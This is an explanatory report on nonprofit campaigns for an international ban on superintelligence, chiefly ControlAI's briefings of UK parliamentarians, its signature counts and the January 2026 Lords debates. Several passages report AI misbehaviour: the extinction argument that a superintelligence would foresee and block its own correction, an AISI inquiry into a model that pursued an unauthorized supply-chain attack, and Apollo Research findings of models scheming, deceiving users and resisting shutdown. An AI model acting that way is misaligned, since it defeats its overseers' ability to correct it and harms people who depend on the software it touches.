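# Professional campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence

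## The demand for a ban and the two camps it divides

Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is hypothetical AI that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Since late 2024, a few nonprofits have been asking governments to forbid anyone from building it. They mostly use ordinary lobbying methods, such as briefing legislators in private, drafting bills and treaties, and gathering endorsements from well-known people. By September 2026, politicians in London and Washington had proposed bills to ban it.

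*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, sets a much lower bar for superintelligence than some other definitions do. It would count a system that only matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone starts from how AI systems are made. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) describes such systems as "grown, not crafted". Training rewards good behaviour only in the situations the trainers thought to test, so a system may end up with aims they did not intend. People can correct a weak system, but one far better than any person at planning, persuasion and research could anticipate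 the correction and prevent it. It might well want the land, energy and materials that people need to live. On this view, the system could kill everyone without malice, and people would get no second try. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

One can support a ban on a weaker premise than that. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour grant in the campaign group ControlAI's strategy paper, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, that some experts have ideas about how to build superintelligence safely. But they argue that there is no consensus on any of those ideas, and that the one thing most experts can agree on is that "it won't kill us if we don't build it".

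As of December 2026, nobody has built such a system. But the best models can already complete software jobs on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an inquiry into why one of these models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

### Four demands

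People who want AI "stopped" or "controlled" may be asking for any of four things.

Safety rules for frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, let companies build stronger ones as long as they test them and disclose certain facts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a transparency regime of this kind, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, but neither limits how capable a system may become.

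A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable systems, whether or not they are close to superintelligence. It can end on a set date or after a particular event. Sanders and Casar, for example, pair their ban with a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. The idea has spread beyond activists. By autumn 2026, MIRI could cite calls for a possible industry slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees.

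A conditional ban forbids superintelligence until someone shows that stated conditions hold. MIRI adopted this aim in 2023, when it began to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human knowledge has caught up. HIC, a grassroots group that Vael Gates founded, wants a verifiable agreement under which no company or country may develop superintelligence without "strong scientific evidence that it can be controlled". A conditional ban has no fixed end date, so it would be permanent if the evidence never arrived.

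Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the senator proposed a permanent ban, with no conditions under which it would be lifted. ControlAI's position is less clear. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in an online discussion that it is "unclear to us" whether humanity should eventually look for ways to develop superintelligence safely, but argued that a globally enforced ban has to come first in any case. Supporters of permanent and conditional bans can therefore work for the same treaty for years, and would split only when someone claimed to have met the conditions.

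In principle, a ban differs from a pause because it applies only above a capability threshold. In practice the difference is smaller. Miotti and colleagues concede that a prohibition would at a minimum slow down general-purpose AI considerably and make countries give up economic and military advantages, because a state that waits until a lab is about to cross the threshold has probably waited too long.

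ControlAI opposes a moratorium on data centres, which is popular in parts of the United States but is a different demand from a ban on superintelligence. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* gives the reasons: a domestic building ban restricts one part of the supply chain, companies may find ways around it, and developers in China would continue.

### Insiders and pause advocates

The four demands sort the people who worry about AI into two loose camps. Incrementalist insiders want safety rules and work with governments and AI companies to get them. AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to top models. Companies would be unlikely to give that access to a body that lobbied to close them down. GovAI, a think tank that began at Yale in 2016 and moved to Oxford before becoming independent, does policy research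 and runs fellowships that bring people into the field. It has offices in Washington and London. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is even closer to power. When the US administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the CAIS Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* described a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race". It drew on a strategy that CAIS founder Dan Hendrycks had written with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI.

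Pause advocates call publicly for a halt to frontier AI development. Their best-known street protest groups are PauseAI and Stop AI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, and its local branches hold small, lawful protests outside AI companies' offices. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstader founded Stop AI a year later, after what PauseAI describes as its leaders' refusal to let them break the law. These details come from *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a November 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer.

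The demands of ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute place them among the pause advocates. Their published accounts show no money from AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute has a policy of refusing it. But their daily work looks much more like that of the insiders.

### The quarrel after 2023

The two camps started from a shared concern about the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Two months later CAIS published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists signed it, as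 did the heads of the top AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman. The sentence proposed no policy, which is surely part of why they could sign it.

A disagreement followed about how to talk to politicians. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a dialogue between two pseudonymous writers, Orpheus and hath. In it, Orpheus describes holding some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in Washington in May and June of 2023, while working on projects at CAIS. Orpheus had first consulted 10 to 20 specialists in AI governance, most of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent figure said outright that Orpheus should not go. The staffers were curious and grateful, and many asked whether there was draft legislation. Orpheus came to think that Washington's professional culture punished people for saying plainly what they believed, but acknowledged that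 some insiders would lose influence if they were fully direct.

Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI turned this complaint into an accusation, arguing that international agreement has made so little progress because "experts have failed to be consistently open about their concerns". They report that most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain extinction risk. They are raising money based on this diagnosis, so it deserves scrutiny. Orpheus's account supports the claim about silence but fits less well with the idea that lack of awareness is the main obstacle. Many staffers already found the risk believable and said they were glad somebody else was working on it, but had no plans of their own. Of everyone Orpheus met, about four both cared a lot and were well placed to help with a bill.

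Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the insiders' approach with the Biden order, AISI and the network of similar institutes abroad, and parts of the EU's AI Act. It adds that these gains proved fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to dilute and delay its act. Insiders also fear that a popular campaign would harm the issue. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to fall for misguided proposals and to discredit serious organisations by associating them with "perceived crackpot protesters". On the other side, Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch objects that some safety people still sort AI companies into good and bad when all are "participants in the same race to the bottom". Transformer is itself an interested party, as it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the biggest donor to the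 insiders, and that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.

### What makes a campaign professional

Transformer calls ControlAI "the most professionalized of the activist groups focused on AI". Among other things, it has paid staff whose whole job is to brief politicians. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author from a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI put the number at about three in the UK, out of 9 to 15 employees in all.

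ControlAI models its work on a sales funnel, the series of steps by which a company turns strangers into customers. Staff contact a lawmaker, hold a briefing, ask for a signature on a short campaign statement, and later look for a speech or an article. ControlAI tracks a number for each step, and Miotti and colleagues write that they can assign one of these numbers to a fresh graduate with the instruction to "make it go up". They overstate the value of this method in thinking that it leaves no danger of staff fooling themselves about progress. A count of signatures measures support for the statement's wording, and the statement ControlAI gives to UK parliamentarians asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems without mentioning a ban.

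ControlAI also employs policy researchers and gets help from parliamentary lawyers to write definitions, model agreements and bills that politicians can use. The congressional staffers had asked Orpheus for exactly this kind of material. ControlAI also courts journalists and pays or persuades popular video makers to cover the subject. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction.

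Protesters instead aim to put pressure on companies and get noticed. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI. That September, Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day demonstration was too easy to ignore. Protest can carry serious risks. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that reports linked to a Stop AI member. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but this was just what Leicht had worried about. ControlAI holds no demonstrations, though it flew a blimp over the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It mobilizes the public through online tools, which more than 30,000 people have used to write to their legislators.

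### Three organisations

Andrea Miotti founded **ControlAI** in October 2023. The London-based group grew out of Connor Leahy's AI startup, Conjecture, and Leahy now directs ControlAI's American work from Washington. At the end of 2024 the group dropped earlier causes such as deepfakes to work only on extinction risk, and in 2025 it had fewer than 15 staff. Miotti and colleagues name no current donors in their 2026 fundraising appeal.

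Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded **MIRI** in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, based in Berkeley, California, did technical research until about 2022, then turned to warning about the dangers of AI. It spent roughly $7.1 million in 2025. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy as the largest recent donor, with $15.9 million, followed by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, with $5.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million in early 2026.

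**The Future of Life Institute (FLI).** Five founders, among them the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, launched FLI in Massachusetts in May 2014. It has more than 20 full-time staff and offices in the United States, Brussels and London. It is by far the richest of the three. Its *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. One donor supplied 99% of that year's revenue. This was evidently the Lightcone Foundation, a related body that gave $45.2 million. Buterin is FLI's largest donor over its lifetime.

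The two camps disagree, but they share funders. ControlAI's strategy document devotes over 500 words to attacking the influence of Open Philanthropy, now renamed Coefficient Giving, which is funded by Moskovitz's fortune. Tallinn has given to both MIRI and FLI. He is also a backer, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, of a research fund described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

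### Main events

- **December 2024:** ControlAI starts writing to UK parliamentarians it has never met.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI puts a draft treaty online with it.
- **October 2025:** FLI releases the Statement on Superintelligence, with signatories from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon.
- **December 2025:** Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI testify to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.
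- **18 March 2026:** A cross-party group of UK MPs tables an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency.
- **2026:** Canadian MPs and senators back a call for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.
- **Mid-2026:** A bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted, reaches the UK Parliament.
- **3 September 2026:** Sanders announces the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington.

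## How ControlAI recruited UK parliamentarians

ControlAI has published its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), and encourages others to copy it. The first step is to design policies that would stop superintelligence and the technologies that lead up to it. The second is to tell everyone who matters in a democracy about the danger, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and to press each of them to take a public position on those policies.

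ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* first proposes a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. It would also prohibit some AI abilities that could help produce superintelligence, such as automated AI research and hacking. Companies would need a licence to develop advanced AI, and before running a system, they would have to show that it would not use a forbidden ability. ControlAI hopes countries will pass such laws one by one until enough of them want a treaty.

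ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* defends the plan by comparing it with others, such as that of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If METR's tests worked perfectly and revealed something terrible, METR would tell a company or a government, but the company could carry on regardless. If the DIP worked perfectly, countries would have banned superintelligence and a treaty would enforce the ban. This comparison of best cases leaves out how likely each plan is to work, and a plan to persuade most of the world's governments could easily fail to persuade them. ControlAI has a better argument about growth. Insiders compete for a limited number of influential jobs, so doubling their money may not double their influence, but a campaign with more staff can always find another legislator to brief.

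ControlAI first tried the plan in the UK, where it had no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, says it gave its first briefings in September 2024 and began briefing systematically in November. ControlAI's page about the UK also gives November as the start, but its annual report gives December. So does lgonza, whose comparison of ControlAI with other campaigns is the source of many of the figures below.

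### From a cold email to a signature

According to the earlier of García Martínez's two accounts of the briefings, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), the campaign began with a search for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, which was slow. Emailing strangers worked better, because it took almost no effort and more people than expected agreed to meet. Many did not answer the first or second message, but García Martínez kept writing, on the theory that a busy office deals with whatever is at the top of the inbox that day. García Martínez reports that nobody got angry and some people were grateful. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tried to ask whether a colleague might also be interested.

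Parliamentarians said yes partly because they had nobody else to ask. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. Members of the House of Lords often have less help, and some have none. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They also welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". However, legislators who don't have time to read up on a subject before a meeting probably don't have time to check what the visitors told them either.

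A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez advises against opening with an unsupported claim that AI could cause human extinction, because a policy adviser from a small nonprofit lacks the authority to make it and the listener will only ask how. García Martínez instead hands over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk with its list of signatories, explains who the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The parliamentarian scans the page, sometimes remarking on a familiar name such as Bill Gates, and the discussion then turns to why these people are worried.

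Some parliamentarians suspect the heads of AI companies of talking up their product to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is good evidence that the scientists and employees are sincere, but weaker evidence that the chief executives are.

The next argument compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to prove that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies have to run trials, and regulators have to certify an aircraft before it takes passengers. If AI is dangerous in a comparable way, its developers should have to show that it is safe before they go ahead. A listener who rejects this conclusion must either deny that AI resembles these industries or think that their safety rules are excessive. Most parliamentarians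 follow the point easily. But the argument only supports testing and licensing, and the case for banning superintelligence also requires the claim that no developer could pass the test. According to García Martínez, ControlAI's staff moved on to that case once lawmakers understood the issue better.

The staff also bring examples, such as a 2024 experiment in which Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that leading AI models were capable of scheming. Apollo's video of the main results takes less than two minutes. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. They often asked to keep the newspaper articles that García Martínez brought. ControlAI had also worked with the polling company YouGov on a survey in which 79% of respondents supported creating a UK AI regulator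 and 87% wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it.

García Martínez also records some of the resistance. One staffer said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. One parliamentarian thought that a company's board would step in if its AI posed unacceptable risks, because that is what boards are for. Others were defeatist, asking how governments would manage this if they could not get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez argued that this difficulty is a reason to act before companies release the technology.

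The second account, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers the period to February 2026. By then García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Party mattered less than García Martínez had expected. Meetings went differently with parliamentarians who had, for example, a background in computing or experience working on environmental problems, where countries also struggle to act together.

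Since British politicians are polite, García Martínez does not put much weight on compliments. He looks for actions that require some commitment, such as introducing a colleague, offering to sponsor an event or, above all, signing. At first the staff had little to suggest after signing. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to complain about going home "very aware" but still not knowing what to do. The staff now bring up next steps earlier in the meeting. After signing, a supporter can make a public statement and then use parliamentary tools such as asking ministers questions, calling a debate or proposing an amendment.

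### What signatories agree to

ControlAI asks every UK parliamentarian to endorse the same short text, which its *Campaign Statement* gives in full next to the supporters' names. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They distinguish specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and economic growth, from superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". They then ask the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

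The first part of the statement reports what other people have said. It is true, and a parliamentarian could accept it while privately thinking that the scientists are wrong. Signatories only imply their own view about extinction. They do say directly that superintelligence would endanger national security, which is a strong claim for a legislator to make. In the last part, they ask the government to do something it had already promised. None of this commits signatories to supporting a ban, whereas ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

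ControlAI tends to describe the signatures in stronger terms than these. When Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, signed in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". Goldsmith may well have meant this, but he could have signed the same words to make a weaker claim.

When ControlAI's staff first showed the text to a number of MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed it. ControlAI kept the word because it was central to the message, and over 100 parliamentarians signed. It is unclear whether more would have signed a version without the word, since ControlAI never offered one.

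García Martínez acknowledges that the statement differed from ControlAI's real aim. The statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition of lawmakers, and staff made the case for a prohibition in later conversations. By December 2025, some MPs were calling for one in debates and newspaper articles.

### How fast the list grew

According to García Martínez, the first few supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wants to be the first to sign up to something unusual. The number of supporters then grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as staff gave more briefings. After that, recruitment became easier. Supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings were simpler to arrange, more constituents were writing to their MPs through ControlAI's online tool, and MPs could see that people they trusted had already signed.

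The published counts are consistent with this account until the end of 2025. ControlAI had just over 20 supporters less than three months into its pilot. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three of them had signed, or roughly 25. ControlAI announced 85 supporters in early November and had 90 less than a week later. On 9 December, Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* that the list had passed 100. ControlAI therefore gained about 10 supporters a month over the summer and autumn, and grew faster than that for a few weeks.

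After that the pace fell. lgonza counts 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. That is fewer than 25 new names in five months. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, still put the number at "more than 125", and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gave the same figure later in the summer. The message may still have been spreading "faster and faster", as García Martínez thought in early 2026, even though signatures were coming in more slowly. By then ControlAI had started asking its supporters for harder things, including an amendment to a government bill, and its staff may have cared less about adding names to the old statement. The lawmakers who were easiest to persuade may also have already signed.

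About one in three briefings led to a signature in May 2025, and Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives a later rate of about one in two. lgonza gives 48.5% for lawmakers who were not supporters before the meeting. ControlAI had held about 160 meetings by May 2026. At that rate, if all of these were first meetings, they produced about 78 signatures, and about 47 people signed by another route. lgonza mentions some who signed by email and others who signed in person before the meeting began, and credits emails from constituents with 5 to 10 signatures. Many of the rest may have signed because of a colleague, which would support García Martínez's account of how the list spread.

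Neither Miotti nor lgonza says how many lawmakers ignored ControlAI or turned it down. Miotti says the outreach went to all lawmakers, and those who agreed to a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI were presumably more sympathetic than those who did not reply. Fewer than half of the remaining MPs would therefore probably sign if ControlAI could meet them all.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

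To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and subject. For each, they estimated how many people signed up, how long it took, how many staff worked on Parliament, how much the campaign asked of its supporters, and what advantages it started with, such as founders with political connections.

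The writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group founded by some of ControlAI's staff. They got some of their data from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and concluded that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. They disclose all of this and invite criticism. Their figures are detailed enough to check their conclusions, some of which hold up better than others.

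Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit national legislators. Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters before the 2024 election, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months during the war in Gaza. The table shows sign-ups per month for ControlAI and the other six campaigns, calculated from lgonza's totals.

| Campaign and starting year | Who signed up | Number | Period | Per month |
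|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | MPs, on a parliamentary motion | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| ControlAI (2024) | MPs, peers and devolved legislators | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | MPs | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | MPs and peers | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | mainly Conservative MPs | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
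| Results UK (1986) | members of cross-party groups | over 375 | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Conservative MPs | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |

ControlAI's rate is 7.8 a month over the 16 months lgonza uses, but about 6 a month counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began.

lgonza and the co-author consider Zero Hour the closest match. It is a small organisation that asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill, and on the totals ControlAI recruited about twice as fast. Zero Hour's 246 supporters were all at Westminster, however, while 32 of ControlAI's were not. Without those 32, ControlAI's rate drops to 5.8 a month. Zero Hour's supporters were also mostly MPs, 192 of them against 54 peers. That comes to 2.9 MPs a month over five and a half years. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, which is also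 2.9 a month. So the two campaigns recruited MPs at the same speed, and ControlAI's whole lead came from the Lords and the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up MPs two and a half times as fast as ControlAI did.

Peers have some influence because they debate and amend laws, and some of those ControlAI recruited were once senior ministers. But they are unelected, and MPs decide whether a government survives. A campaign for a legal ban will need support in the House of Commons.

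The claim that ControlAI used its staff more efficiently than any comparable campaign is also weakly supported. ControlAI won about 31 supporters a year for each of its three parliamentary staff. lgonza thinks Zero Hour won about 45 a year with one or two such staff, or between 22 and 45 each, so ControlAI's rate could be higher or lower than Zero Hour's.

lgonza and the co-author are on firmer ground about how unfamiliar the subject was. When Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere that they could find, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. They go too far in saying that ControlAI started without any public sentiment in its favour. García Martínez was using the YouGov figures in meetings by the spring of 2025, and they show large majorities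 for regulation, which is what the statement asks for.

Of the two campaigns at the top of the table for signing up MPs, the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 and the People's Pledge contributed to the 2016 referendum. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge this and note that both campaigns had built public support, which ControlAI was only beginning to do.

They also went through official records of ministers' meetings from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted at least 530 in which ministers discussed AI with the industry or its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, they found 314 such meetings, or about five a week, and none with ControlAI. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI lab DeepMind alone had 37 meetings at DSIT.

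The comparison is not like for like, as lgonza and the co-author acknowledge. AI companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers. MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can count how often the companies see them. Meeting businesses is also part of a minister's job. Still, ministers decide what the government puts in its bills. Apart from briefing the prime minister's office, ControlAI has mostly talked to people who can press the government but cannot make that decision.

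### What a signature is worth

In early 2026, Gabriel Alfour, who devised the DIP, cited the 112 signatures collected by then to argue that other AI safety organisations had been wrong to avoid talking about extinction. A critic on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, objected that only about 35 of the 112 were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons. The critic looked up five of those MPs at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on other AI topics, such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres. The critic doubted that any MP had AI takeover among their top five issues.

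The critic also pointed to a motion from 3 February, signed by 33 MPs, about AI chatbots that pretend to be human and may harm children. If a backbench motion on chatbots can attract as many MPs as a year of briefings, perhaps many MPs simply dislike AI and will sign most complaints about it. Another reader argued that informing lawmakers may be enough to get them to sign a vague statement, but that they have to be convinced before they will pass a law that stops companies making a lot of money.

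Alfour replied that the critic had missed the point. Experts had told ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation, but 112 politicians had now signed a statement about all three. Alfour also saw the signatures as the start of a series of public political acts, each harder and more important than the last, and noted that there had already been two debates in the House of Lords. The critic admitted to having forgotten the debates but was unimpressed, since the Lords debate several subjects every day.

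If the experts said what Alfour reports, he is right about them, because a few signatures are enough to show that politicians will listen. But his essay also claimed that ControlAI's approach works better than testing models or supporting AISI, and the number of signatures cannot show that. The critic's evidence is also weak, because five MPs is a very small sample and an internet search can easily miss a question asked in a committee. The chatbot motion is the stronger objection, although protecting children from chatbots is an easier cause to support than one involving extinction.

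Hansard, the official report of what members say in Parliament, is searchable by name and keyword, so a researcher could count how often each signatory mentioned superintelligence in the year before signing and the year after. The researcher would also need to count mentions by similar members who never met ControlAI, because the subject was in the news and interest was probably rising everywhere. lgonza and the co-author concede that they cannot tell how many supporters would have reached the same view without a briefing. ControlAI could test this in its next country by writing first to a randomly chosen half of the legislature, then comparing the two halves six months later.

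The 46 or so MPs who support ControlAI could lose their seats at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is less exposed to a single party's defeat because its supporters come from several parties.

Evidence on whether signatories went on to do more is limited and mixed. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that came out of the briefings, against 125 signatures, so at most about one signatory in six had spoken out by May 2026. At least two of the eleven MPs who co-sponsored the amendment to the government's bill had signed ControlAI's statement. Several MPs who signed a letter organised by the protest group PauseAI UK, about Google DeepMind's safety commitments, later spoke in a parliamentary debate that the group had helped to organise.

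Not all supporters want what ControlAI wants. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords, was the campaign's leading voice in the summer of 2026. When Ahmed interviewed her in July, she called superintelligence an existential risk and wanted the government to recognise it formally as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". She also complained that the UK was falling behind in AI development and said that success would include serious investment in British AI. These views are compatible, but they do not amount to support for a ban.

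The clearest test so far of ControlAI's support in Parliament came in September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, including fifteen former ministers, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that would prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so if everyone who signed the letter came from that group, roughly three-quarters of it had moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. The real share is probably lower. The broadcaster Floella Benjamin, for example, signed the letter but is not among the supporters ControlAI names on its campaign page. Still, the letter is the best reason to think that many of the earlier signatures reflected real commitment, because it was harder to sign than the original statement, especially for Labour members,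 whose government does not support the bill.

Goldsmith also signed the letter. On the day it went out, he asked the government in writing what it was discussing with other countries about regulating superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He wrote that existing regulators would go on overseeing most AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI was sharing information with its counterparts abroad. He did not mention superintelligence or the binding regulation that Goldsmith and the others had asked for.

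## From signatures to a UK bill banning superintelligence

ControlAI's supporters could press the government only by using their positions in Parliament. The House of Lords was the easiest place to start, because a peer can ask the government a question, open a short debate on it and get a minister's reply. These debates end without a vote. In January 2026 peers held two on superintelligence, three weeks apart.

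### Ministers answer the Lords

The government was already open to criticism on this subject. Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than a year after taking office, the party had not introduced a bill to do so, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

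On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had recently warned about autonomous systems that might evade human control. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech and asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. Parallel Parliament (2026) republishes the Hansard transcript.

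Other speakers had apparently read similar material. Baroness Ritchie mentioned ControlAI's briefings, and several peers quoted the same warnings from AI executives. Baroness Cass, who spoke eighth, dropped some quotations because others had already used them. Peers who use a campaign's briefing may still mean what they say, but a dozen speeches that draw on the same quotations are weaker evidence of alarm than a dozen prepared independently. Baroness Kidron, however, worried more about Britain's dependence on American technology firms, and Baroness Bennett doubted that today's language models would ever reach human-level intelligence.

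Lord Goldsmith asked whether the very large data centres used for AI should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. The most advanced AI depends on scarce chips in these data centres, some of which are in Britain.

Lord Leong replied for the government and accepted none of Fairfax's three requests. He pointed to AISI, which had tested more than 30 frontier models, and to a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI controllable. He said existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, with the medicines regulator, for example, dealing with AI in healthcare. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general-purpose AI a free pass. Leong answered that AI has many layers and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. Clement-Jones's question identified the weak point in the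 government's approach, because rules about use can't help with a system that escapes its developers before anyone uses it.

In the debate on 29 January, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. But in much of his speech he made a milder request for safeguards, so that development would go ahead only in a controllable way. Lord Stevenson teased him for "concealing the real purpose of it in a rather confusing title". Ten peers spoke before the minister, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. About half wanted a moratorium or a prohibition, and the rest had doubts.

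The doubters gave different reasons. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted the government to consult on the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their models to AISI, which tests them only by voluntary agreement. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, argued that nuclear weapons have spread even though building them takes large, visible plants, and that superintelligence would be much easier to hide. He said that if the West stopped on its own, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first.

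Markham's argument about hiding is weak at the moment because, as Goldsmith had said three weeks earlier, a terrorist group cannot quietly assemble a frontier data centre. The argument would become stronger if better methods made training cheap. Markham was also attacking a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked about an international one. His objection does apply, however, to the bill that ControlAI later wrote, which would ban superintelligence in Britain first.

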